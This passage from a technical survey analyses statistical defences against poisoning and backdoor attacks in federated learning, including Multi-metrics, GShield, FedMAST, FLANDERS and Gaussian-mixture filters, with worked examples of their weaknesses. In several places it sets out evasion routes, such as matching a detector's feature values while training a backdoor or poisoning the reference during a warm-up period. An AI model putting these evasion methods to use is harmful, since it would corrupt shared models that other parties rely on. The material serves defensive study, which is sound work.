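where Σⱼ denotes a sum over the clients. Finally, it calculates the sample covariance S of these vectors and scores each client by

δᵢ² = tᵢᵀ S⁻¹ tᵢ

The server averages only the updates from a fixed share of the clients, those with the lowest scores. In Huang's tests, keeping 30% worked best, and any share from 10% to 70% gave a low attack success rate.

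The Manhattan and Euclidean lengths of an update complement each other because their ratio shows how evenly the client spreads its changes across parameters. The updates (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have a Euclidean length of 5, but their Manhattan lengths are 5 and 7. An attacker who keeps one length normal may still have an unusual value of the other.

Huang also argues that Manhattan length discriminates better than Euclidean length in high dimensions, because the gap between the longest and shortest vectors is larger by a factor of √d. But Manhattan lengths are also larger by about that factor. For random vectors with independent entries, the gap shrinks relative to the typical length at the same rate for both. Whitening also removes differences of scale, so this argument cannot explain why the feature helps.

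The cosine feature is less informative about direction than it appears. If the global model has length 10 and an update of length 1 is perpendicular to it, the cosine between the model before and after the update is 10/√101 = 0.995. If the update points along the model, the cosine is 1. For small updates, the feature therefore depends mostly on the length of the part perpendicular to the model, whichever way that part points. *MESAS*, another defence with several hand-made features, uses the same comparison. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023), which introduced MESAS, suggests comparing the clients' updates with each other instead to gain more information about direction.

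### A distance from zero

The score has the form of a squared Mahalanobis distance, except that the server does not subtract the mean of the vectors tᵢ. The entries of tᵢ already measure deviation, so zero means perfect agreement with the other clients. Subtracting the mean would raise the score of a client that agrees unusually well with the others.

Writing t̄ for the mean shows what the omission does:

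δᵢ² = (tᵢ − t̄)ᵀS⁻¹(tᵢ − t̄) + 2t̄ᵀS⁻¹(tᵢ − t̄) + t̄ᵀS⁻¹t̄

The first term is the ordinary squared Mahalanobis distance and the last is the same for every client, so only the middle term can make clients rank differently than they would by that distance. With a single feature, the middle term raises the score of clients that disagree more than average and lowers the score of the rest, as it should.

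With correlated features, it can do the opposite. Suppose two of the sums each have a standard deviation of 1, with means of 4 and 2 and a correlation of 0.9. By the formula from the earlier two-parameter example, a client with exactly average sums, (4, 2), scores (16 − 14.4 + 4)/0.19 = 29.5. A client with (4, 3) is average on the first sum and one standard deviation above average on the second, but it scores only 17.9, so the server would exclude the average client first.

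The omission did no visible harm in practice. Huang compared the formula with a version that replaces the pairwise sums with each client's deviation from the mean. Under the hardest attack, the attack success rate was 3.06% with the pairwise sums and 7.14% with the deviations. Main-task accuracy was also slightly higher with the pairwise sums.

Scores still have an upper limit despite the omission. If nine clients have the same value of a feature and a tenth differs by c, each client's differences from the others sum to c for the nine and 9c for the tenth. The squared scores are 0.16 and 12.7, whatever the size of c. A fixed threshold would have to account for this limit, but Multi-metrics only ranks the clients, and the tenth always ranks as the most divergent.

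### Whitening and the choice of features

Huang tested four backdoor attacks. In model replacement, the attacker scales up its update. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), several malicious clients each use one part of the trigger. In the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, the attacker keeps its model within a fixed Euclidean distance of the global model. The edge-case version of PGD also trains on inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have, here mislabelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes.

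On CIFAR-10, Multi-metrics cut attack success from 64.8% to 0.56% for model replacement, from 90.4% to 10.0% for DBA, from 14.4% to 0.56% for PGD and from 55.1% to 3.06% for the edge-case attack. Main-task accuracy was 0.6 percentage points lower than with plain averaging for model replacement and PGD, 0.3 points lower for the edge-case attack and 0.4 points higher for DBA. Attack success fell from 61.4% to zero on a dataset of consumer loans, and it fell from 89.2% to 5.8% on tweets.

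The next table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 when the server uses only some of the features or scales each feature by its maximum instead of whitening them.

| Features and scaling | Model replacement | PGD | Edge-case PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 64.80% | 14.44% | 55.10% |
| Manhattan | 0.56% | 25.56% | 64.80% |
| Euclidean | 0.56% | 17.78% | 54.08% |
| Cosine | 2.22% | 30.00% | 66.84% |
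| Manhattan and Euclidean, whitened | 1.11% | 28.63% | 67.35% |
| Euclidean and cosine, whitened | 0.56% | 16.11% | 63.78% |
| Manhattan and cosine, whitened | 1.67% | 23.68% | 6.63% |
| All three, scaled by the maximum | 0.56% | 25.56% | 62.24% |
| All three, whitened | 0.56% | 0.56% | 3.06% |

Every version stops model replacement, because a scaled-up update is extreme on its own. The stealthier attacks get past every version that uses a single feature. Most of the incomplete versions do worse than plain averaging, probably because excluding honest clients gives more weight to any attacker who remains. If the server keeps three of ten clients and one of those three is malicious, that client's share of an equally weighted average rises from a tenth to a third.

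The last two rows use the same features, so their results differ because of the scaling. Scaling by the maximum gives the features similar ranges but ignores their correlations. Whitening also measures whether a client's features fit together as other clients' do. The two lengths of a client's update tend to rise and fall together, so a mismatch between them lies in a low-variance direction, like update B in the earlier examples. This explanation is incomplete, because whitening the two lengths alone did nothing against the edge-case attack, and most of the protection came from Manhattan length and cosine similarity together.

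The model replacement and PGD results call for caution because maximum scaling gives exactly the same main-task accuracy and attack success as Manhattan length alone. Either the Manhattan feature determined every ranking in those runs, or the paper repeats one set of results by mistake. The edge-case figures differ, so the main comparison doesn't depend on which explanation is correct.

### A covariance matrix from ten clients

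Each experiment in Huang's paper drew ten clients per round from a population of 100, 200 or 2,000, according to the appendix. The attacks on rare inputs used one malicious client every tenth round, while the attacks with a trigger pattern used four in every round.

The server estimates the six distinct entries of a three-feature covariance matrix from ten vectors, which is enough to compute an inverse but not a precise one. For independent Gaussian vectors, the inverse would be 1.8 times too large on average. That factor doesn't affect the ranking, but errors that vary by direction do. Even if all the true variances were equal, the largest sample eigenvalue would typically be four or five times the smallest. Huang calls the resulting weights dynamic because they adapt to each round's data, but with ten clients, much of the change from round to round may be chance.

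The paper requires only more clients than features. With four clients, the minimum, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance would give every client a squared score of 2.25. The ranking would depend entirely on the middle term in the expansion above, which appears only because the server does not subtract the mean. A round of 30 clients would meet the rule of ten vectors per coordinate.

A single attacker can also dominate an estimate from ten clients. In the example with nine equal clients and one that differs, the tenth client accounts for 90% of the variance. It still ranks as the most divergent because the other nine agree with each other. This advantage disappears as the number of attackers grows. If four of the ten clients share a value that differs by c from that of the six honest ones, each attacker's differences from the other clients sum to 6c, and each honest client's sum to 4c. With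 five attackers, all the sums are equal, and with six, the honest clients look more divergent.

Huang reports that Multi-metrics and all the defences compared with it failed when half of the clients were malicious. When clients are selected at random, a single round can reach that proportion even if less than half of the population is malicious. If 30% of a large population is malicious, a random round of ten contains at least five malicious clients 15% of the time. If half of the population is malicious, this happens 62% of the time.

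### Later tests of Multi-metrics

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) found Multi-metrics much weaker in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*. They tested it with 20 clients, four of them malicious, on image data spread evenly among the clients. Over six attack settings on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged 61.1% with Multi-metrics and 61.7% with plain averaging. On CIFAR-100, it averaged 99.3% with Multi-metrics and 97.5% with plain averaging.

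Xu and colleagues attribute such failures to backdoor attackers also training on the main task. The weights that matter for that task account for most of an update's length, so honest and malicious updates have similar lengths. A single cosine captures only the overall direction. Xu and colleagues' defence, AlignIns, also takes the 30% of entries with the largest absolute values in each update and checks how often their signs match the majority sign across clients. It held attack success to 2.2% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on CIFAR-100 in the same tests.

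Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, found that Multi-metrics gave partial protection. They also used 20 clients, with Fashion-MNIST data split unevenly among them and a plain trigger pattern. With 30% malicious clients, the attack success rate was 48.1% under Multi-metrics and 92.4% under plain averaging. With 40%, the rate under Multi-metrics rose to 82.2%, close to the 95.3% without a defense.

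Both groups were testing a competitor to their own method, and such comparisons often favour the newer defence. Attackers also made up a fifth or more of the clients in their experiments, whereas Huang's edge-case result of 3.06% comes from an experiment with a single malicious client in every tenth round. That difference may explain part of the gap, but Huang also reported only 10.0% attack success with four attackers among the ten clients in every round. The low figures in the original paper therefore look specific to its attacks and settings.

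Attackers who know the defence are even harder to stop. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) gave an attacker full information about each defence and found that one to four malicious clients out of 20 were enough to defeat any defence used alone. Multi-metrics, however, held against eight when the server combined it with a second defence.

### Attacks that each design misses

ARIBA uses the pattern of changes inside each kernel but not the correlations between kernels, so an attacker can combine individually normal kernels in a way that no honest client would. It also examines only one layer, so an attacker can evade it, as with a last-layer defence, by leaving that layer unchanged. The server could make this harder by choosing the layer at random each round.

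Counting marks can also miss an attack concentrated in a few kernels, because each kernel adds at most one mark, however extreme it is. A client that makes huge changes to ten of its 192 kernels and trains the others honestly gains at most ten marks, which is less than one standard deviation in the example with correlated marks. Adding up the distances instead would expose this client, but an honest client could then be flagged because of one unusual kernel.

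Multi-metrics covers every layer, so moving the backdoor from one layer to another doesn't help an attacker if the three features stay unusual. But many different updates have the same values for all three features. Suppose the global model is (10, 0) and two clients send the updates (2, 2) and (2, −2). Both updates have a Manhattan length of 4 and a Euclidean length of 2.83, and both resulting models have a cosine similarity of 0.986 to the global model. Multi-metrics therefore gives the two clients the same score, although their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.21 and 80 under the honest covariance from the earlier two-parameter example.

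Three features barely constrain the direction of an attacker's update in a model with millions of parameters. A malicious client can first train honestly on its own data, record the three feature values, and then train the backdoor under the constraint that its final update has the same values.

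## Taking the covariance from earlier rounds or trusted data

ARIBA and Multi-metrics estimate the covariance from the same round they score, so poisoned updates can distort it. A server can instead estimate the mean and covariance from updates presumed clean, and score new updates against this reference. The FedRR detector and F-Secure's elliptic envelope worked this way. New poisoned updates then can't mask themselves, because they don't affect the estimate. In the two-parameter example, update B still scores 28.8 no matter how many clients send it.

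A reference set can also hold many more updates than a single round. But it must contain no poisoned updates, and honest updates must still vary as they did when the server collected it. If the set is small, the threshold must allow for the inflated scores of updates that weren't used in the fit.

### Reference updates from trusted data

A server with some clean data can train on it to produce its own reference update. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) does this with the FLTrust defence, using 1,000 clean images, 100 from each class. In every round, the server trains a copy of the model's final part on these images with the same settings as the clients. It discards client updates that point away from the resulting trusted update and rescales the others to the trusted update's length.

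The server computes a new reference every round, so it can't go out of date. But a single trusted update gives a direction but no covariance. To estimate a covariance, the server could divide the 1,000 images among 50 imitation clients and train a copy of the model on each share. Those 50 updates would differ only because small samples vary by chance, whereas real clients' updates also differ because their data come from different sources. The estimated variances would therefore be too low in the directions where clients' data differ, and the server would exclude honest clients.

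*FL-CLEANER* (2025) describes the same difficulty for a detector that scores clients by an autoencoder's reconstruction error. With non-IID clients, the server can't deduce real clients' errors from its own sample training. *FL-CLEANER* therefore sets the cutoff from each round's errors. It accepts clients in order of increasing error and stops at the first large gap.

### GShield

GShield takes its reference from the first rounds of federated training. Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, published in December 2025, assume that no client is malicious during an initial "safe" period of 5, 10 or 15 rounds. In each of these rounds, the server takes five steps:

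1. It extracts the last layer's gradient from each client's update.
2. It calculates the cosine similarities between these gradients.
3. It splits the clients into two clusters with K-means.
4. It keeps the larger, denser cluster and averages only those clients' updates into the model.
5. It records the mean and standard deviation of the similarities in that cluster.

At the end of the period, the server averages the recorded means and standard deviations to get μ and σ, and fits a Gaussian distribution with these values. In later rounds, it gives each client a similarity score simᵢ and accepts the client if

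dᵢ = |simᵢ − μ| / σ ≤ z

where z is a fixed threshold. Sameera K. M. and colleagues call dᵢ a Mahalanobis distance. That is correct, but with a single variable the Mahalanobis distance is just an ordinary z-score. The cosine turns thousands of gradient entries into one number before the server calculates any variance, so the correlations between parameters play no part.

The clustering step also distorts the reference. *FLAME* (2021), a defence that lets the number of clusters vary, warns that forcing updates into two groups can remove many honest clients when none is malicious. GShield forces this two-way split throughout the safe period. Suppose honest scores follow a bell curve, K-means splits them at the mean, and the server always keeps the upper half. The server's estimate of σ is then 60% of the true value, and its estimate of μ is 0.8 standard deviations too high. A threshold meant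 to exclude 1% of honest clients would exclude about 23%.

Malicious updates in the current round may still affect honest clients' scores, even though the reference is fixed. The algorithm doesn't define simᵢ exactly, but it appears to be a client's average similarity to the others in the round. Suppose honest clients have a similarity of 0.6 to each other and 0.2 to malicious ones. If six of 25 clients are malicious, each honest client's average falls from 0.6 to 0.5. With a reference mean of 0.6 and σ = 0.05, every honest client is then two standard deviations below the mean.

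Sameera K. M. and colleagues compared GShield with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and *FLAME* on non-IID data, using 50 clients, half of whom took part in each round. The only attack was label flipping from one chosen class to another, with 5% to 25% of the clients malicious. The table shows the share of examples from the attacked class that the model still classified correctly when 25% of the clients were malicious.

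| Dataset | Best other defence, 5 safe rounds | GShield, 5 safe rounds | Best other defence, 15 safe rounds | GShield, 15 safe rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 (network traffic) | 0.2% | 76.8% | 2.4% | 62.3% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network intrusions) | 59.9% | 83.7% | 58.1% | 91.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.8% | 92.3% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| EMNIST digits | 87.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 88.4% |

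GShield led in every case, by a wide margin on network data and sometimes by very little on images. A longer safe period, which gives a larger reference, helped on two datasets and hurt on the other two. Some of the variation is probably noise, since on CIC-Darknet2020 with five safe rounds, all five defences protected the attacked class better with 10% malicious clients than with 5%. Sameera K. M. and colleagues don't report how many honest clients GShield excluded, so we can't tell from the results whether the clustering step caused the false alarms that the calculation above predicts.

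### Poison in the reference

In all of these experiments, the malicious clients joined only after the safe period. If they were present from the start, they could mask themselves by contaminating the reference. Suppose honest clients' scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and malicious clients' scores have a mean of 0.4 with the same spread. Against a clean reference, a typical malicious client has a d of 4. If a fifth of the clients in the reference are malicious, μ falls to 0.56 and σ rises to 0.094, so d falls to 1.7 and the server accepts the client. Because GShield never refits its reference, this masking could last for the rest of training rather than a single round. Sameera K. M. and colleagues leave updating the reference to future work.

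K-means may remove malicious clients during the safe period, but an attacker can evade it. *FLAME* describes a case where some malicious clients plant a backdoor while others send random models, and K-means clusters the backdoored models with the honest ones.

Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, tested what happens when poisoning starts in the first round. Their defence, FedMAST, describes each update by 22 features, such as its length and the share of the change in each part of the network. It compares these features with those of other clients' updates in the same round and of past updates. The test began with no stored history and had one malicious client among the ten in each round. FedMAST accepted the poisoned updates in its two warm-up rounds, and attack success reached about 20%. It rejected all 98 poisoned updates after that. This result is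 more encouraging than the GShield calculation, but FedMAST did not rely on history alone, because it also compared clients within each round.

### A detector for a model's latest update

Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, combine a clean reference with a full covariance matrix. Their detector, MIST, is for an organisation that fine-tunes its own model on data it can't fully trust and wants to know whether the latest update planted a backdoor, also called a trojan. This setting isn't federated, so there are no clients to compare, and MIST instead scores the change from one version of the model to the next.

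To build the reference, MIST splits trusted training data in half, trains a model on one half and fine-tunes it on the other. It repeats this 15 times with different splits. Before and after fine-tuning, it makes a histogram, or spectrum, for each class of the last convolutional layer's values on the clean test images that the model assigns to that class. The Euclidean distance between the two histograms measures how much the update changed the model's handling of that class.

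Each clean update gives a vector with one entry per class. MIST calculates the mean and covariance of the 15 vectors and applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. It flags a new update if its squared Mahalanobis distance exceeds the 0.1% chi-square threshold, with one degree of freedom per class.

Fifteen vectors are very few to estimate a covariance from, since the vectors have one dimension per class and the four datasets have between 8 and 43 classes. For ten classes, the chi-square threshold is 29.6, but without shrinkage the exact threshold for new Gaussian vectors would be about 800. For the 43 classes of traffic signs, the sample covariance is zero in at least 29 directions, so the distance in those directions depends entirely on shrinkage.

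Across eight attacks, the detector still classified 95% of models correctly and flagged none of the 40 clean ones. It made no errors on traffic signs. It did worst on photographs of faces, where it missed one to five of the ten trojaned models in each attack.

It isn't clear how much the covariance contributed, because Pasini and colleagues did not run the detector with a simpler distance for comparison. In a preliminary test without the full detector, the spectral distances alone ranked a trojaned model above a clean one 95% of the time on average.

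Pasini and colleagues tested an ageing reference. After one additional round of clean fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 89%, and MIST flagged six of the 40 clean models. They suggest rebuilding the reference when new clean data become available.

### Pooling several rounds

A server without trusted data can pool the updates from the last T rounds. With n clients per round, this gives nT vectors, but they provide less information than nT independent ones if the same clients keep returning, because a client with unusual data is likely to deviate in a similar way each time.

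Suppose the same n clients take part in every round, and a client's deviations in any two rounds have a correlation of r. A variance is an average of squared deviations, and for Gaussian data the squares have a correlation of r². The effective number of vectors for estimating a variance is therefore about

nT / (1 + (T − 1)r²)

With 50 clients, 20 rounds and r = 0.5, the server has 1,000 vectors, but they carry only about as much information as 174 independent ones. Adding rounds cannot raise this effective number above n/r² = 200. The server could then use 17 coordinates under the rule of ten vectors per coordinate, compared with five for a single round and 100 if all the vectors were independent. Pooling works better when the server draws new clients each round from a large population, as with phones, than when the same 20 hospitals take part in every round.

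The server should subtract each round's mean from that round's updates before pooling them. Otherwise, it counts changes in the mean between rounds as variance. If honest updates have a variance of 1 within each round, but a mean of 4 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest, the pooled variance is 5. An update three standard deviations from the current mean would then score only 1.3. Poisoned updates may also have shifted the current round's mean, so a median is a safer centre for the new scores.

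### An out-of-date reference

Pooling more rounds also means relying on older ones, and honest updates change as training converges. *FLAME* finds on three datasets that their average length shrinks in later rounds. *Recycling Model Updates in Federated Learning* reports that consecutive gradients point in similar directions, but that these directions change gradually during training. Those gradients come from centrally trained models, so they are only indirect evidence about how differences between clients change.

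When updates shrink, an old covariance matrix makes their scores too low, so the server can miss poisoned updates. If honest updates become half as long but keep the same pattern, their variances fall to a quarter. A poisoned update that would score 28.8 against the current covariance scores only 7.2 against the old one, below the 1% threshold of 9.21. The server can correct for this by dividing all updates in a round by their median length.

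A change in the pattern of variation is harder to correct and can make the server flag honest updates. Suppose the two parameters in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.9 when the server built its reference, and that has since fallen to 0.5. Both variances are still 1. An honest client sends (1, −0.5).

| Covariance used | D² of (1, −0.5) | Share of honest updates above 9.21 |
|---|---|---|
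| Old, correlation 0.9 | (1 + 0.9 + 0.25) / 0.19 = 11.3 | about 20% |
| Current, correlation 0.5 | (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 0.75 = 2.33 | 1% |

Neither entry is unusual, and the parameters' individual variances haven't changed, so a diagonal covariance would not have raised this alarm. The full Mahalanobis distance is more sensitive to drift because it also depends on the correlations staying the same.

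One remedy is to refit the reference regularly, as Wang and colleagues do when they train a new shadow model. Another is to use a rolling window, as FedMAST can, of accepted updates from the last 20 rounds, adding only those with below-average suspicion from rounds that raised no alarm. This makes it harder for an attacker to move the reference, but it also favours the most typical honest updates. In a normal distribution, the half of the values closest to the mean has only 0.38 times the standard deviation of the whole, so a server that selected updates this way and used a fixed threshold would exclude many honest clients. FedMAST instead sets its thresholds from the spread of scores in the current round. It also ignores part of the reference when most clients in a round lie very far from it, since that suggests the reference is wrong.

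Subramanian and colleagues ran their main tests with a fixed reference from 50 rounds without attacks. Against an attack that aligns each layer of the poisoned update with honest updates, removing FedMAST's history cut the share of poisoned updates it rejected from 99.7% to 67.5% and raised attack success from 1.2% to 5.7%. Against the distributed backdoor attack, removing only the historical score left attack success at about 1% but raised the share of honest updates rejected from zero to 9.1%.

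These results support keeping a history, but they don't test a historical covariance matrix. FedMAST scales each feature separately by its median and typical deviation. It also scores certain pairs of features jointly as √(z₁² + z₂²), where z₁ and z₂ are the scaled deviations. This is a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, so it ignores the correlation between the two features.

### Forecasting updates

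If honest updates change predictably, a server can forecast them instead of assuming that they stay the same. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, do this with a filter called FLANDERS. The server arranges the clients' models as the columns of a matrix Θₜ and predicts each round from the one before:

Θₜ ≈ AΘₜ₋₁B

The matrix A describes how parameters influence each other, and B does the same for clients. The server fits both to the last two rounds, using only 500 randomly chosen parameters to limit the computation. It scores each client by the squared Euclidean distance between its actual and predicted models, so it needs no covariance matrix. Before refitting, it replaces each flagged model with the client's previous one or with the global model, so that detected poisoning doesn't affect later forecasts. The first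 round has no earlier models to forecast from, so Gabrielli and colleagues recommend a robust method such as Krum.

FLANDERS was tested against four untargeted attacks on four image datasets with 100 clients. When 20% of clients were malicious, it flagged all of them and no honest clients in three of the attacks. In the fourth, which searches for the most damaging update, it caught only 13% of the malicious clients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, fewer than the 20% that random selection would catch. When 80% of clients were malicious, it made no errors in any test.

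In every reported case, the precision (the share of flagged clients that were malicious) equals the share of malicious clients that were flagged. This happens only when the server flags exactly as many clients as are malicious, and a real server wouldn't know that number. Gabrielli and colleagues also left backdoors out of their threat model. A backdoored model that changes steadily from round to round could be as easy to forecast as an honest one.

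## Honest clients with unusual data, and poison that stays within the normal range

Even when a server has enough clean updates to estimate the mean and covariance of honest updates well, filtering by Mahalanobis distance produces two kinds of error. The filter flags honest clients whose data differ from most other clients' data, and it accepts poisoned updates that are no more unusual than honest ones. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets attackers deviate further without being flagged, so adjusting it can't fix both errors.

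### One ellipse for two groups of clients

Suppose 50 hospitals train a model together, and 10 of them are children's hospitals. The server compares their updates in two coordinates. Updates from the 40 general hospitals scatter around (0, 0), and those from the children's hospitals scatter around (8, 0). Within each group, each coordinate has a variance of 1, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated.

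A robust covariance estimate such as the MCD fits the 40 general hospitals and treats the ten children's hospitals as outliers. A typical children's hospital then scores 8² = 64, far above the 1% threshold of 9.21. Excluding all ten moves the average update from (1.6, 0) to (0, 0), and the model learns nothing from their patients.

The ordinary estimate uses all 50 updates. Its mean is (1.6, 0), and its variance along the first coordinate is 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 8² = 11.24. The children's hospitals now pass, but so do poisoned updates that don't resemble any honest client's. The last column of the table shows the scores when each group has its own ellipse and the server uses the nearer one.

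| Update | D², fitted to general hospitals | D², fitted to all hospitals | D², one ellipse per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical children's hospital, (8, 0) | 64 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Poisoned, (4, 0) | 16 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Poisoned, (−6, 0) | 36 | 5.1 | 36 |

The server can't determine from the updates alone whether to trust the smaller group, because ten attackers could send exactly what the children's hospitals send. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) point out in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* that no defence can distinguish malicious clients from honest clients with outlying losses, so any guarantee has to assume a limit on how much honest clients differ.

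### False alarms and missed attacks on uneven data

*FedCLEAN* (Ben Ghali, Bellafqira and Coatrieux, 2025) measured how many honest clients five detectors block when clients' data are uneven. None of the detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance, but all have to separate unusual honest clients from malicious ones. The tests used 100 clients, half of which took part in each round, and each client had handwritten digits from only two of the ten classes. The last column of the table comes from a test in which 30% of clients reversed the signs of their updates.

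| Detector | Honest clients blocked, no attack | Accuracy, no attack | Attackers missed, reversed signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedGuard | 82.0% | 61.4% | 12.8% |
| FedCAM | 48.0% | 93.0% | 50.6% |
| FedCVAE | 46.8% | 80.8% | 44.6% |
| FLEDGE | 4.2% | 93.3% | 0% |
| FedCLEAN | 0.1% | 93.7% | 0% |

With no attack and no defence, the model reached 93.6% accuracy. FedCAM came close to that even though it blocked almost half of the honest clients, so false alarms don't always noticeably reduce overall accuracy.

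Uneven data explain only part of the false alarms. FedCAM and Li and colleagues' autoencoder both block every client with an above-average reconstruction error, which is about half of the clients even if they are all honest and alike. FedGuard keeps only models that reach a certain accuracy on synthetic examples, which is hard for a client that has seen only two classes. It blocked 82% of honest clients, and still blocked 56% with a milder split of the data.

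FedCLEAN uses the same kind of gap rule as *FL-CLEANER*, with a cutoff at the first gap wider than 30% of the range of errors. This worked against the crude attacks in the tests, such as reversed signs, added noise and updates scaled up tenfold. But an attacker whose error is only slightly above the highest honest client's would leave no such gap. Detection can also vary sharply between attacks. FLEDGE caught every client that reversed the signs of its updates but missed 70.9% of those that scaled their updates.

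Uneven data also help backdoors get past defences. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Two Heads Are Better than One*, tested nine earlier defences with 20% malicious clients and five kinds of uneven data. When clients had similar data, nearly all attack success rates were below 10%. On Fashion-MNIST, the success rate of the Neurotoxin attack against *FLAME* rose from 0.24% to 41.7% when each client had only two classes. Against FLGuard, the success rate of a simple trigger-pattern attack rose from 3.6% to 41.4% when clients had very different amounts of data. Adding different levels of noise to clients' images had the least effect.

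Lyu and colleagues' plots show honest updates spreading towards the poisoned ones as clients' data become less similar. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that attack success rose as clients' mixtures of digits became more different. *GuardFed* (2025) gives the general reason that statistical defences rely on honest gradients resembling each other.

### Comparing clients with their own past

A server can avoid some of these false alarms by comparing each client with its own earlier updates. *KeTS* (Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli, 2025) gives every client a trust score that starts at 1. Each round, the server lowers the score according to how much the client's update differs in direction and length from its previous one. If the two updates have a negative cosine similarity, the score drops to zero and the server never selects that client again. In effect, every client has its own mean, so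 a children's hospital that always sends updates near (8, 0) raises no alarm.

In tests with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, KeTS kept MNIST accuracy above 82% under six untargeted attacks. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 83.8% and KeTS 83.7%. But KeTS needs clients that return often, and the tests selected 80 of the 100 in each round. Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge that a client that trains on the same flipped labels every round sends consistent updates and therefore looks honest.

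### A separate covariance for each group

A Gaussian mixture model describes honest updates as several groups, each with its own mean and covariance. If group k contains a share wₖ of the clients, the density of updates is

p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K)

where N is the Gaussian density and K is the number of groups. The usual fitting method, expectation–maximisation, starts from a rough guess and alternates between two steps. It calculates the probability that each update belongs to each group, then recalculates the groups' shares, means and covariances using those probabilities as weights. The server can then score each update by its Mahalanobis distance from its most likely group.

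To choose K, the server can minimise the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is p ln n − 2 ln L, where p is the number of fitted values, n is the number of clients and L is the likelihood of the updates under the model. In the hospital example, a second group adds six values: two for its mean, three for its covariance matrix and one for its share. With 50 clients, these add 6 × ln 50 = 23.5 to the BIC. The second group also lowers −2 ln L by about 71, so two groups give the lower BIC. If the groups were 3 apart instead of 8, −2 ln L would typically fall by less than 23.5, and the server would fit one stretched ellipse.

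The mixture estimates each covariance matrix from fewer updates. With five coordinates, two groups require 41 fitted values instead of 20, and the ten children's hospitals provide only two updates per coordinate. Even with two coordinates, the maximum score in a group of ten updates is 8.1, so no update that the model assigns entirely to that group can reach the threshold of 9.21. If the groups vary in the same way around their means, the server can reduce the problem by pooling the deviations from both groups into one shared covariance matrix.

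If five malicious clients send similar updates far from everyone else's, a mixture may also fit an ellipse around them, and they will all score low. The server then needs other evidence to decide which groups are honest. Lyu and colleagues' defence, GeminiGuard, accepts updates that lie close to any cluster centre. It then gives less weight to clients whose models process a small set of reference examples differently from other clients' models. On Fashion-MNIST, it held the success rate of a backdoor based on rare inputs to 0.6% or less for every kind of uneven data tested.

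### Mixtures and encrypted updates

*A Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Model Against Model Poisoning Attacks* (Yazdinejad, Dehghantanha and colleagues, 2024) combines a Gaussian mixture with the Mahalanobis distance for clients that encrypt their updates. An internal auditor examines the similarity and distribution of the encrypted gradients to separate honest clients from malicious ones. The system uses additive homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Computing a covariance matrix also requires multiplying entries, and additive encryption can't multiply two encrypted numbers, so the privacy of such a system depends on what the auditor can decrypt.

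*SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same combination to train an intrusion detector for internet-connected devices. A trusted auditor, which also generates the clients' keys, first trains a mixture of two groups on gradients labelled benign or malicious, then uses the BIC to adjust the number of groups. Two groups might not be enough, since honest clients alone can form two, as the hospitals do.

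Soomro and colleagues found that fitting a new mixture in every round gave unstable results on uneven data. They therefore blend each round's fitted parameters θ with the earlier ones:

θₜ = αθₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θ(new)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the past. The auditor also tracks how much each client's distance changes between rounds, and it accepts, down-weights or rejects the client's update.

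Its distance threshold is a constant k times the standard deviation of benign clients' distances, which can be too low in high dimensions. For Gaussian updates with a known covariance, D averages about 10 in 100 dimensions, but its standard deviation is only about 0.7. With k = 3, the threshold would be about 2.1 and the server would flag every honest client. To avoid this, k would have to grow roughly as √d.

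In one test that closely resembles the hospital example, half of the 20 clients had only normal network traffic and half had only attack traffic. When malicious clients flipped the labels of normal traffic, the attack success rate was 0.6% with SecureDyn-FL and 100% with the other defences tested. Accuracy without an attack was 98.4%. These figures are for the whole system, which also clips and prunes updates and gives each client a personal classifier. Soomro and colleagues assumed that attackers neither cooperate nor adapt to the defence.

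### How far accepted poison can move the average

Suppose the server knows μ and Σ and accepts every update with a Mahalanobis distance of at most r. Honest clients send μ on average, and a fraction ε of the accepted updates are poisoned and equal to μ + Δ. The average is then

(1 − ε)μ + ε(μ + Δ) = μ + εΔ

The distance of Δ is at most r, so the average moves by at most εr standard deviations of honest updates along Δ. Attackers can't move it further by sending different poisoned updates, because the average of several shifts is never longer than the longest of them.

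The allowed distance r grows with the number of coordinates. The table uses ε = 10% and a threshold that accepts 97.5% of honest Gaussian updates.

| Coordinates (d) | Threshold for D² | Allowed distance r | Shift of the average (εr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.35 | 3.06 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 20.5 | 4.53 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 129.6 | 11.4 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,089.5 | 33.0 | 3.3 |

In 1,000 dimensions, an honest client's update deviates from the mean by about one standard deviation in each coordinate. An attacker can instead use the whole allowed distance in one coordinate and leave the other 999 at the mean. With 45 honest clients, chance moves their average by about 0.15 standard deviations in any given direction, so a shift of 3.3 standard deviations is about 22 times as large. The attacker can also push in the same direction every round, while chance errors tend to cancel out.

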